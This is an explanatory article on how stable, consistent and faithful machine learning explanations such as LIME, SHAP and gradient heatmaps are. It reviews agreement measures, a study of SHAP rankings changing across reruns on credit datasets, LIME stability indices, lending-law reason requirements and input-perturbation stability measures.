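# Consistency and stability of machine learning explanations across samples and datasets

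## What it means for an explanation to be stable, consistent or faithful

Explainable AI is the study of why machine learning models produce their outputs and how to explain this to people. Many models that predict well are too complex to read. A deep neural network may have millions of parameters and an ensemble of decision trees thousands of branches, so no loan officer or doctor could check a decision by going through them. Researchers have therefore written separate programs, called explainers, that take a trained model and one of its predictions and produce an explanation of that prediction. The most common kind of explanation is a list of attributions, which are numbers that represent how much each input feature contributed to the output.

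Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's probability of default at 0.85, while its average for other applicants is 0.20. An explainer might attribute 0.30 of the 0.65 difference to the size of the loan, 0.28 to low savings, 0.05 to the length of the loan and 0.02 to the number of other debts. This is a local explanation, because it concerns one prediction. Averaging the absolute values of each feature's attributions over many applicants gives a global explanation, which summarizes how much each feature influences the model's predictions in general.

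According to Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, lenders, hospitals and public agencies use lists of the factors behind a model's prediction to justify decisions, and people usually read these lists as rankings. A loan applicant may ask for a smaller loan if the list puts loan size first, or wait a year if it puts low savings first. If the same software could have produced either list on the same day, the advice is of little use. A list is stable if it stays the same under changes that should not affect it, and faithful if it describes the model correctly. It can have either property without the other.

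### How explainers produce a list

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be nearly linear close to a single input. Their program makes thousands of altered copies of the input by removing randomly chosen parts, such as words of a text or patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model g to the outputs, choosing the coefficients that minimise

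Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the model's output on the altered copy z, and z′ is a string of ones and zeros that shows which parts of the original remain. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, so close copies count most. A cap on the number of features keeps the result short enough to read. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

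LIME's coefficients depend on the random draw of perturbed copies and on the kernel width σ, neither of which is a property of the model being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) thought LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because copies far from the original input carry little weight. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) lists LIME among the explainers whose scores can vary significantly from run to run.

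SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes its rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who earn a sum together should divide it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to features that produce a prediction together. Take d features, and let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The attribution of feature i is then

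φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. The right-hand bracket is the amount that feature i adds when it joins S. The left-hand bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the features arrive in random order. So φᵢ is the average amount that i adds, over all possible orders of arrival.

If a model uses two features, loan size and savings, its expected output might be 0.20 when neither is known, 0.40 with loan size alone, 0.30 with savings alone, and 0.80 with both. Loan size adds 0.20 if it is added first and 0.50 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. Savings add 0.10 or 0.40, which averages to 0.25. The two values sum to 0.60, the difference between 0.20 and 0.80. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that always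 sum correctly, give zero to a missing feature, and never lower a feature's attribution when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more.

A model that expects four numbers cannot run on two, so SHAP has to fill in the missing values. It keeps the applicant's own values for the features in S, takes the remaining values from a sample of other people's records, called the background data, and averages the model's output over those records. Changing the background data therefore changes the quantity SHAP computes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate the general point with a model that multiplies its two inputs, at the point (1, 1). Compared with a reference record of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. Compared with (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it, because the first already has its final value. Both attributions are correct,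 since each explains the change from a different reference record. When features are correlated, mixing one person's values with another's can also create applicants unlike anyone in the data, and the model's output for them means little.

An exact calculation needs the model's output for 2ᵈ sets of features, where d is the number of features. Sarpong and Commey call this generally infeasible above about twenty features. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, uses only a sample of the sets. Like LIME, it estimates the attributions by weighted linear regression, but its weights would give the exact Shapley values if every set were included. The attributions can therefore vary with the random choice of both background records and sets. TreeSHAP is a fast, exact algorithm for tree ensembles that avoids sampling the sets.

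Gradients are a faster way to explain neural networks. The plain gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every feature. For an image, the result is a heatmap over the pixels. But a rate of change at one point can mislead. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but the curve has flattened by then and its gradient is only 0.034. The gradient therefore makes x look almost irrelevant, even though x accounts for the entire output.

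Integrated Gradients repairs this by adding up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example it returns 0.993, and in general its attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). It requires choosing a baseline x′, which plays the same role as background data in SHAP. A black image is a common choice, but it gives black pixels zero attribution even where the model responds to darkness.

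SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. This removes much of the speckle from heatmaps, but the user must choose how much noise to add. Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, the classic design for images. Their last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, sums the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The output marks regions of the image, and its values do not add up to the prediction.

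### Five kinds of variation

Two explanations can differ because the explainer drew different random numbers or because something else changed. These cases need separate names, since a disagreement that is a defect in one may be correct in another.

| What changes | What stays the same | Term |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random seed, the number that starts its random draws | Model and input | Rerun stability |
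| The input, slightly | Model and explainer | Input stability |
| The sample, usually for another with the same label | Model and explainer | Cross-sample consistency |
| The random seed in training | Training data and procedure | Retraining stability |
| The training data, the background data or the data being explained | Training procedure and explainer | Dataset stability |

Disagreement between reruns is the clearest case, because the model and the applicant are unchanged and the difference can only come from the explainer. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM contain no random step, so they pass this test automatically. In its online catalogue of explanation metrics, the German research centre DFKI therefore treats the test as necessary only for nondeterministic methods.

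If two similar inputs get different explanations, the explanation method is not necessarily at fault, because the model itself may behave differently on them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) raise this difficulty in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, which measures the largest change in an explanation relative to the change in the input. If a classifier relies partly on background noise, and on different noise in each image, an engineer looking for faults would want the explanation to show the noise, but someone trying to learn about the objects in the image would not. They conclude that the right degree of stability depends on the explanation's purpose.

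There is even less reason to expect explanations to agree across different samples. Two people may be refused a loan for quite different reasons, and an explainer that gave both the same list could obscure that difference. Explanations also need not match after retraining, because two models can make the same predictions by different reasoning. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations, excludes agreement between retrained models from its definition of a good explainer.

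The literature does not keep these cases apart by name. Dembinsky and colleagues found the terminology inconsistent, and the examples are easy to collect:

- Conti and colleagues use "stability" for agreement between reruns, and cite earlier authors who use it for agreement between similar inputs.
- Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call agreement between similar inputs "robustness". Dembinsky and colleagues call it "continuity", and keep "consistency" for reruns.
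- *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine text, images and other data, reports that authors often use "stability" and "robustness" interchangeably. It also describes a "stability" score by Janssens and colleagues that compares top features across different splits of the data.
- In *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), "robustness" means that several different explainers agree about one model, and that different models receive different explanations.

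"Consistency" has another sense, which causes confusion. Lundberg and Lee use it for the last property in their proof, that a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. SHAP values are provably consistent in this sense, but two runs of Kernel SHAP can still disagree about the leading feature. A reader who meets the word in a paper therefore has to check what the authors varied.

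### Measures of agreement

Five measures recur in this literature. The l2 distance is the ordinary geometric distance between two lists of numbers, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the lists. It is 1 when they are proportional and does not depend on their overall size.

The other three use only the order of the features, normally by absolute attribution. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σδ²/(d(d² − 1)) when there are no ties, where δ is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. The top-k Jaccard distance is one minus the share of features common to both top-k lists, out of all features that appear in either. It is 0 when both lists contain the same k features, in any order, and 1 when they have none in common. Rank-biased overlap gives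 most weight to the top of the ranking. In the version that Hwang and colleagues use, A(j) is the fraction of features that the two top-j lists share, and the score is

(1 − p) · Σ pʲ⁻¹ · A(j) + pᵈ

with j running from 1 to d and p = 1 − 1/d. Identical rankings score 1.

How similar two lists appear can depend heavily on which of these measures is used. For example, the bank's attributions might be (0.30, 0.28, 0.05, 0.02) in one run and (0.28, 0.30, 0.05, 0.02) in a second. The cosine similarity is 0.998 and the l2 distance is 0.028, so both measures show almost no change, but savings have replaced loan size as the main reason for the refusal. The table compares this change with two others to the original list, swapping the two smallest attributions and doubling all four.

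| Measure | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped | All doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 distance | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.414 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Top-1 Jaccard distance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-3 Jaccard distance | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |

The l2 distance is largest for the doubling, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and smallest for the swap at the top, which would change what the bank tells the applicant. Rank correlation is the same for a swap at the top as for a swap at the bottom. Top-3 Jaccard distance is zero for the swap at the top, because the same three features are still in the list, but above zero for the trivial swap between third and fourth place. Only top-1 Jaccard distance and rank-biased overlap rate the swap at the top as more serious. A report that an explainer is "98% stable" means little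 without the name of the measure and, for Jaccard distance, the value of k.

The swap was easy to produce because 0.30 and 0.28 are so close. Conti and colleagues quantify this for an explainer with random noise. They treat each feature's attribution as a distribution over runs, and score the separation of two features from 0, when their distributions coincide, to 1, when they do not overlap. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the true attributions differ by Δ, the separation is (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = Δ/2σ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the gap of 0.02 between loan size and savings, noise of 0.02 gives a separation of 0.55, and the order is not much better than a guess. Noise of 0.004 gives 0.99. Conti and colleagues suggest choosing a minimum separation, reporting how far down the ranking the features meet it, and trusting the order only to that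 depth. In their synthetic tests, that depth shrank as they added more features within the same range of importance. Long lists of minor factors are probably the least trustworthy part of an explanation, whatever the explainer.

### Faithfulness, and why stability is not enough

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model does. Dembinsky and colleagues call this fidelity, and they require both that what the explanation shows is correct and that it leaves out nothing that drove the output. The standard is narrower for a local explanation, which Ribeiro and colleagues say should match the model's behaviour near the input. They point out that a feature with great influence there may matter little elsewhere.

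Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what a person would expect. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out examples. LIME attributed one prediction to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with religion, but the explanation was apparently faithful to the model, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A strange explanation may therefore come from a bad explainer or a bad model, and a reader cannot tell which by inspecting the explanation alone.

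Faithfulness usually can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows the true attributions for a large network. Researchers rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the features with the highest attributions and recording how far the output falls, so a faithfulness score always depends on the test used. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics they found into 41 groups, 18 of which aim directly at fidelity, and they found no universally accepted way to measure it.

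Stability is much easier to measure than faithfulness because it only requires comparing explanations with one another. These comparisons cannot show whether an explanation reflects the model. An explainer that returned (0.30, 0.28, 0.05, 0.02) for every applicant and every model would give identical explanations across reruns, neighbouring inputs, different people, retrained models and models from other datasets. It would get a perfect score on every measure in the table above without ever running the model.

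Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, state formally that if the only aim is to minimise an explanation's sensitivity to small input changes, the best solution is a "vacuous constant explanation". The scale in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) would also give a constant explanation the top score of 1, because it gives that score to any explanation that does not change under small perturbations. The definition of robustness in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, however, excludes the constant explainer because it requires distinct models to get distinct explanations.

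Milder versions of the problem occur in practice. Sarpong and Commey recount that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random values, guided backpropagation, a once popular variant of the gradient heatmap, still produced visually similar maps. Hwang and colleagues found that condensing SHAP's background data into a few cluster centres made reruns agree closely, but in many settings it also moved the explanations away from those computed with the full data.

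Making an explanation more stable can also make it more faithful. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over a small neighbourhood of the input, and in most cases this made the explanations both less sensitive and more faithful on their own test. The averaging has to be limited, though, because *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that averaging over a region can also reduce faithfulness drastically.

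*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. This is partly true for reruns. If two runs estimate the same Shapley values but put different features first, at least one of them has the order wrong, so instability is evidence of error. Stability is not evidence of faithfulness, however, as the constant explainer shows. For retrained models, even instability is not evidence of error. Suppose two equally accurate credit models rely mainly on different features, one on savings and the other on loan size. A faithful explainer has to return different lists for them, and an explainer with perfect retraining stability would be wrong about at least one.

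## Sampling noise when one loan refusal is explained several times

German Credit is a public dataset of about a thousand loan applicants that researchers often use to test credit models. Hwang and colleagues trained an FT-Transformer on it, a neural network that adapts the transformer design of language models to tables. The model gave applicant 187 a 0.94 probability of being a bad credit risk. One run of SHAP listed loan size, existing credit lines and loan length as the three main reasons. Another run on the same model and applicant listed three different reasons: savings, checking account status and credit history.

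Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on this applicant:

| Feature | Median attribution | Lowest to highest | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan size | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
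| Loan length | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

The medians of the first four features lie within 0.017 of each other, while each feature's attribution varies by at least 0.037 between runs. Six features can appear in the top three, and which of them do depends on the random draw.

Applicant 187 is an extreme case. In a simulation of randomly scrambled rankings, only 0.2% of sets of five disagreed as much as this applicant's five lists, while 68% disagreed as much as the lists of the median applicant in German Credit. For that median applicant, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs. Most people in this dataset would get a fairly steady list, but an applicant can't tell from a single run whether theirs is steady.

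### Where chance enters

SHAP's averages depend on which background records it draws. Suppose the model's output has a standard deviation of 0.2 across background records. The average over 100 records then has a standard error of 0.2/√100 = 0.02, as large as the gap between loan size and savings in the bank example above. Some of this error cancels when SHAP subtracts one average from another, because both use the same records. Halving the remaining error takes four times as many records.

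Randomly sampling sets of features, usually called coalitions, also adds noise. German Credit has 16 features and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 coalitions. Hwang and colleagues limited Kernel SHAP to 1,024 of them, one in 64, so two runs with identical background records can still differ. Their other three main datasets have ten features or fewer, and therefore at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions. Kernel SHAP can cover all of these, which leaves the background records as the obvious source of noise.

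Hwang and colleagues also used every training record as the background, which helps to separate the effects of background and coalition sampling. On a small diabetes dataset with 313 training records, disagreement between runs fell to zero after rounding. On German Credit, with 790, the top three features still differed in roughly 9 to 13% of comparisons for the two neural networks they tested. Those runs all had the same background, so the coalitions are the likely cause.

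### How often the reasons change

The main study used 100 background records, the number used in SHAP's tutorials, and covered five kinds of model, from single decision trees to the FT-Transformer. Separate seeds controlled training and the explainer, so Hwang and colleagues could hold the model fixed and vary only the background draw. Five runs give ten pairs of explanations per person, and the percentages below are shares of all these pairs. The researchers also fixed the explainer and varied the training seed. This usually changed explanations more than varying the explainer's seed did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones.

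To judge whether a disagreement is large, they built two random baselines. The one for l2 distance divides a total attribution of T = 0.4 among the features according to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for random shares that sum to one. The expected squared distance between two such lists is

2T²/(κ + 1) · [1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r)]

where r of the d features receive a fraction ρ of the total on average, and a larger κ keeps the draws closer to that average. Hwang and colleagues tried a range of values for ρ and κ and used the square root of the lowest result as their threshold. For Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers from a Kaggle competition, the formula puts it at about 0.125.

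The baseline for rankings is a Mallows model, which produces randomly reordered copies of one ordering of the features. Each pair of features in the wrong order multiplies a copy's probability by q. Hwang and colleagues set q between 0.3 and 0.5 and again used the lowest average distance as the threshold, which is 0.298 for the top-3 Jaccard distance on German Credit.

With these thresholds, the share of pairs that exceeded the l2 baseline rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. The rankings looked far less stable. The table gives the results for the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background records.

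| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs above the top-3 baseline | Pairs with different leading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income (US census survey) | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The contrast with l2 is real, but the thresholds exaggerate it. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from random backgrounds were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the one computed with the full background, so hardly any pair could have reached the l2 threshold of 0.125. The top-3 threshold is only 0.298, and replacing one of the three features gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, so a pair counts as "above the baseline" whenever its two sets of top three features differ.

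The Mallows model itself often produces such changes. At q = 0.3, a scrambled copy of a long list keeps the original top three with probability (1 − q)(1 − q²)(1 − q³) = 0.62, and two copies have different top threes about 57% of the time. The 49% disagreement on Give Me Some Credit is therefore no more than the baseline would produce. Hwang and colleagues chose the range of q to match the variability they had observed and describe the baselines as yardsticks, not significance tests. It seems safest to read the percentages as plain frequencies.

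The results are troubling, especially on Give Me Some Credit. Two runs on the same borrower disagreed about the most important feature 42.9% of the time, and for 67.7% of borrowers the five runs did not all agree on it. The choice of baseline does not affect these figures. On German Credit and Diabetes, the top feature was much more stable, and most of the changes came lower in the ranking. Agreement also fell as more top features were compared. Averaged over four ways of choosing the background, the share of German Credit pairs of runs with different sets of features rose from 14.3% for the top two to 45.7% for the top five.

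Explanations were even less stable for inputs with very many features. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, the top three features differed in 78 to 84% of pairs, and the top feature differed in 34 to 38%.

### Confident predictions

Confident predictions do not always have stable explanations, so a lender who reruns only the borderline cases may miss unstable ones. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 with predictions between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations generally disagreed more in the uncertain group. But confident predictions also came close to or exceeded the ranking baselines, and on Give Me Some Credit their explanations were less stable than those of uncertain predictions for several kinds of model.

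Hwang and colleagues suggest that small attributions are responsible, though they did not test this directly. The arithmetic supports their suggestion. SHAP's attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and only 6.7% of borrowers in Give Me Some Credit fell seriously behind on their payments. If the average prediction is near 0.067, the ten features' attributions for a borrower with a predicted risk of 0.03 sum to about −0.037, and tiny errors can change the order of attributions that small.

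The 42.9% is a rate across all 9,000 test borrowers, and a lender would approve the great majority of them without ever sending a list of reasons. The rate that matters to a lender is the one among refusals alone, which could be quite different. Applicant 187, refused at 0.94, is evidence that a confident refusal can have unstable reasons, but one applicant is not enough to estimate how common that is.

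### Steadier backgrounds

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, increasing the number of background records from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of pairs of explanations with different top three features from 49% to 19%. Choosing the 100 records more carefully helps less. Compress Then Explain (CTE), which picks real records to match the whole dataset as closely as possible, lowered disagreement about the top feature from 42.9% to 32.0%.

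K-Means reduces the noise much more. It groups the training records into 100 clusters and uses the cluster centres as the background. The centres barely change from run to run, so the explanations barely change either. However, they often differ from the explanations the full background would give. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed from the full-background top three in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, 16% with CTE and 6% with random records. Across all the models, the K-Means figure ranged from 78% to 90%.

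For example, suppose a model gives a default risk of 0.6 to anyone with savings below 100 and 0.1 to everyone else. Two background records with savings of 0 and 1,000 have an average risk of 0.35, but a cluster centre halfway between them has savings of 500 and a risk of 0.1. Averaging the records before running the model gives a different result from averaging the model's outputs, and the difference is the same on every run.

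Whether this is an error depends on what SHAP is supposed to compute. Hwang and colleagues point out that compressing the background changes the target of the Shapley values. On this view, K-Means works well for explaining how an applicant differs from 100 weighted composite borrowers. That is a fair defence only if someone wanted that comparison. Most users compress the background to save time, and an applicant who reads the list will assume it compares them with other applicants.

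The full-background reference also has weaknesses. For German Credit it is only approximate because it samples coalitions, and Hwang and colleagues report the comparison only for Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit. For some neural networks, they found that the sampled and reference explanations summed to different model outputs, with a difference of as much as 0.216 for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit. Something other than the background had changed between those runs. The decision tree figures are more reliable because the tree models do not have this problem.

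The whole study is also limited because it used one test fold per dataset and mostly one background size, and because the explainer's seed did not fully control how Kernel SHAP sampled coalitions. A second estimator, Permutation SHAP, showed a similar pattern of small l2 distances and changing ranks.

### Earlier work on LIME

Credit analysts had run into the same problem with LIME several years earlier. Visani, Bagli and colleagues, who worked partly at the Italian credit information company CRIF, proposed two scores in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020). A practitioner can compute both by running LIME repeatedly on one person's data.

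The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs select the same features. If each run returns p features, the VSI is the number of features two runs share, divided by p and averaged over all pairs of runs. Two runs that each return seven features and have five in common score 5/7, or 71%.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether a feature's coefficient stays the same across runs. LIME's coefficients come from a regression, so each has a standard error and a 95% confidence interval. For each feature, the index is the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, and the final score is the average over features. Because this test is lenient, a low CSI is a clear sign of instability, but a high one is only weak evidence of stability. If the intervals are accurate and equally wide, two of them will overlap more than 99% of the time however wide they are, so imprecise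 coefficients can score as well as precise ones.

Visani and colleagues tried both on a model of 56,311 loan records from several Italian lenders, where about 3% of the borrowers were bad payers. They ran LIME ten times on a borrower whom the model correctly rated as good. With well-chosen settings, the scores were high and the main reasons were sensible: a good credit bureau score and no months with unpaid instalments in the past year. With a poorly chosen kernel width and regression penalty, each run gave a different explanation. They warned that high scores show only that repeated LIME runs agree, and that the explanation may still not reflect the model accurately.

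Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, showed that kernel width trades stability against local fit. A wide kernel gives many copies substantial weight in the regression, so the coefficients vary less between runs, but a straight line fits a curved model worse over a wide region. On a simple test function with one input, widening the kernel raised CSI but lowered R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the line reproduces.

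OptiLIME lets the user set the R² they require and then searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. Visani, Bagli and Chesani asked for 0.9 when they explained the predicted risk of death for two people in an American health survey. One explanation needed a narrower kernel, probably because the model was more curved near that person, so its stability scores were lower. Accepting a lower R² would have made the explanation more stable, but it would then have described the model's average behaviour over a larger region. As with K-Means, the explanation becomes more repeatable partly because it describes something different.

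The separability score of Conti and colleagues, described above, shows which positions in a ranking can be trusted, which VSI and CSI do not. They ran each explainer 50 times on 50 people or items from each of four datasets and counted how many features, starting from the top of the ranking, had a separation of at least 0.9. SHAP did best. With a random forest on the customer-churn and diabetes data, LIME never reached as many features as SHAP, and SHAP's attributions were practically identical in all 50 runs.

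The set-ups differ, which may explain the apparent conflict with Hwang and colleagues. Conti and colleagues gave LIME and SHAP the same background dataset and say the results were identical because the sample was large. Fifty fresh draws of background records would be unlikely to produce identical attributions, so the background probably stayed fixed between runs. If so, their experiment left out the main source of noise in Give Me Some Credit. Reports that SHAP is stable need to state whether the background changed.

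Conti and colleagues also found that a group of features can be reliable even when the order within it is not. On the churn data, LIME's top six features ranked clearly above the rest for about 60% of customers, but its top four did so for only about 30%. A cut-off between two nearly equal features is unstable, so a slightly longer list can be safer than a shorter one.

### What repeated runs cost, and what to report

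Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours on one Nvidia L40S processor to run a single SHAP configuration for 9,000 borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit dataset, and five times as long for five runs. Each run took under ten seconds per borrower, so at that rate five explanations of one refusal would take less than a minute. Ten LIME runs took Visani and colleagues 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, and the OptiLIME search took two to two and a half minutes per person. Computing time is a serious obstacle to auditing a whole loan book, but a poor reason for sending a refused applicant the result of one run. Conti and colleagues found that far fewer than 50 runs usually gave similar separation scores, although five were too few on one of their datasets.

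Averaging the extra runs also improves the explanation. Shapley values depend linearly on the model's expected outputs, so if every coalition is covered, the average of five lists based on 100 background records each exactly equals the list from one run with all 500. The same computation therefore gives a lender both a more accurate list and an estimate of its noise.

Fixing the random seed takes less computation, but it only guarantees that the applicant will see the same list tomorrow. That list still comes from one arbitrary draw, and a different seed might have put another feature first.

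Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution over several runs, as in the table for applicant 187. They define the "stable core" as the features that reach the top three in at least four of five runs, but offer this rule as an illustration, not a tested standard. No feature meets it for applicant 187. The sensible response is to use more background records and coalitions and, if the order still does not settle, to report the leading features as an unranked group. A report should also name the background data.

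### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants a statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", as quoted in WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. Citing internal standards or a failed credit score is not enough, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that these duties apply when lenders use complex algorithms, and noted that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's library entry for the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*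 (2022). It has since removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, but the duty to give reasons is in the Act itself, which only Congress can change. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations sued over the changes to Regulation B in October 2026.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in certain significant decisions about them, and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation using the system, here the lender, must provide the explanation. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the main rules for high-risk systems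 of this kind, including the one that classifies them as high-risk, now start on 2 December 2027, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower can rely on Article 86 before then. Neither the American rules nor Article 86 sets a stability threshold or requires a lender to run an explainer more than once. Either of applicant 187's two lists would be specific enough for Regulation B, but the five runs do not establish which list, if either, contains the principal reasons.

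## Explanations of images and tables under small changes to the input

Even an explainer with no random step can give two nearly identical loan applicants different reasons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in 2018 that this is a fault, because similar inputs should get similar explanations. They reasoned that an explanation is hardly valid if it doesn't also apply to inputs very close to the one it explains. People also use explanations to predict what the model would do with a slightly different input, which works only if the explanation still applies to that input.

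### The local Lipschitz estimate

Their measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the worst case:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of attributions for input x, the bars stand for l2 distance, and x′ ranges over all inputs within a small distance of x. The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, which means that a function's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. If two applicants differ by 0.01 on a normalized scale and their attributions differ by 0.05, the ratio is 5. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no ideal value for the estimate and used it only to compare explainers.

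Nobody can check every neighbour, so they searched for the worst one with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next. They allowed 200 trials per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. For records made up of categories, where a tiny change makes no sense, they compared each record only with real records close to it.

LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but unstable explanations of a small neural network. On handwritten digits, adding a little noise barely changed the model's confidence but sometimes changed the explanations dramatically, especially LIME's. Gradient methods did better, though not well. A search found two photographs of a bull mastiff that a person could hardly tell apart. The model gave them probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their gradient heatmaps were remarkably different.

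These results established the problem, but two other effects can also raise the estimate. LIME and Kernel SHAP use random sampling, so part of the difference between two explanations is noise between runs, and dividing by a tiny distance magnifies it. If reruns on one input differ by 0.02, two inputs 0.001 apart get a ratio of about 20 even when their true attributions are equal. Many of the tests also used random forests, whose predictions jump at fixed thresholds. Two applicants on either side of a threshold can be arbitrarily close and still get different predictions, so the ratio has no upper limit even for a perfect explainer.

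### Measuring change relative to the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, objected that two inputs can be close together while the model treats them differently. They trained a small neural network to separate two rings of points and made slightly altered copies of some points. All the copies kept their predicted class, but the hidden-layer activations of some resembled those of the other class. They argued that an explanation should change in such a case, since its purpose is to describe the model.

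They proposed three measures with the same numerator, the proportional change in the explanation. Only altered copies with the same predicted class count, and each measure takes the worst of them:

RIS = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

RRS = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(r(x) − r(x′)) / r(x)‖, ε)

ROS = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, ε)

Relative input stability (RIS) divides by the change in the input, relative representation stability (RRS) by the change in the hidden activations r(x), and relative output stability (ROS) by the change in the logits z(x), the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The divisions inside the bars are feature by feature, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Higher values mean less stability, despite the names.

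RIS equals RRS multiplied by the relative change in the hidden layer per unit of relative change in the input. This rate of change has an upper limit for any given network, so a low RRS guarantees a fairly low RIS. In the experiments, the resulting upper limit on RIS was on average 233% above the measured value.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues took 100 test records from each of three datasets (German Credit, the COMPAS data on American defendants, and the Adult census data), made 50 altered copies of each record, and compared six explainers against random attributions. SmoothGrad was the most stable on RRS and ROS, by 12.7% on average. RIS was lower than RRS and ROS for every explainer, but this shows little because the three metrics divide by different quantities.

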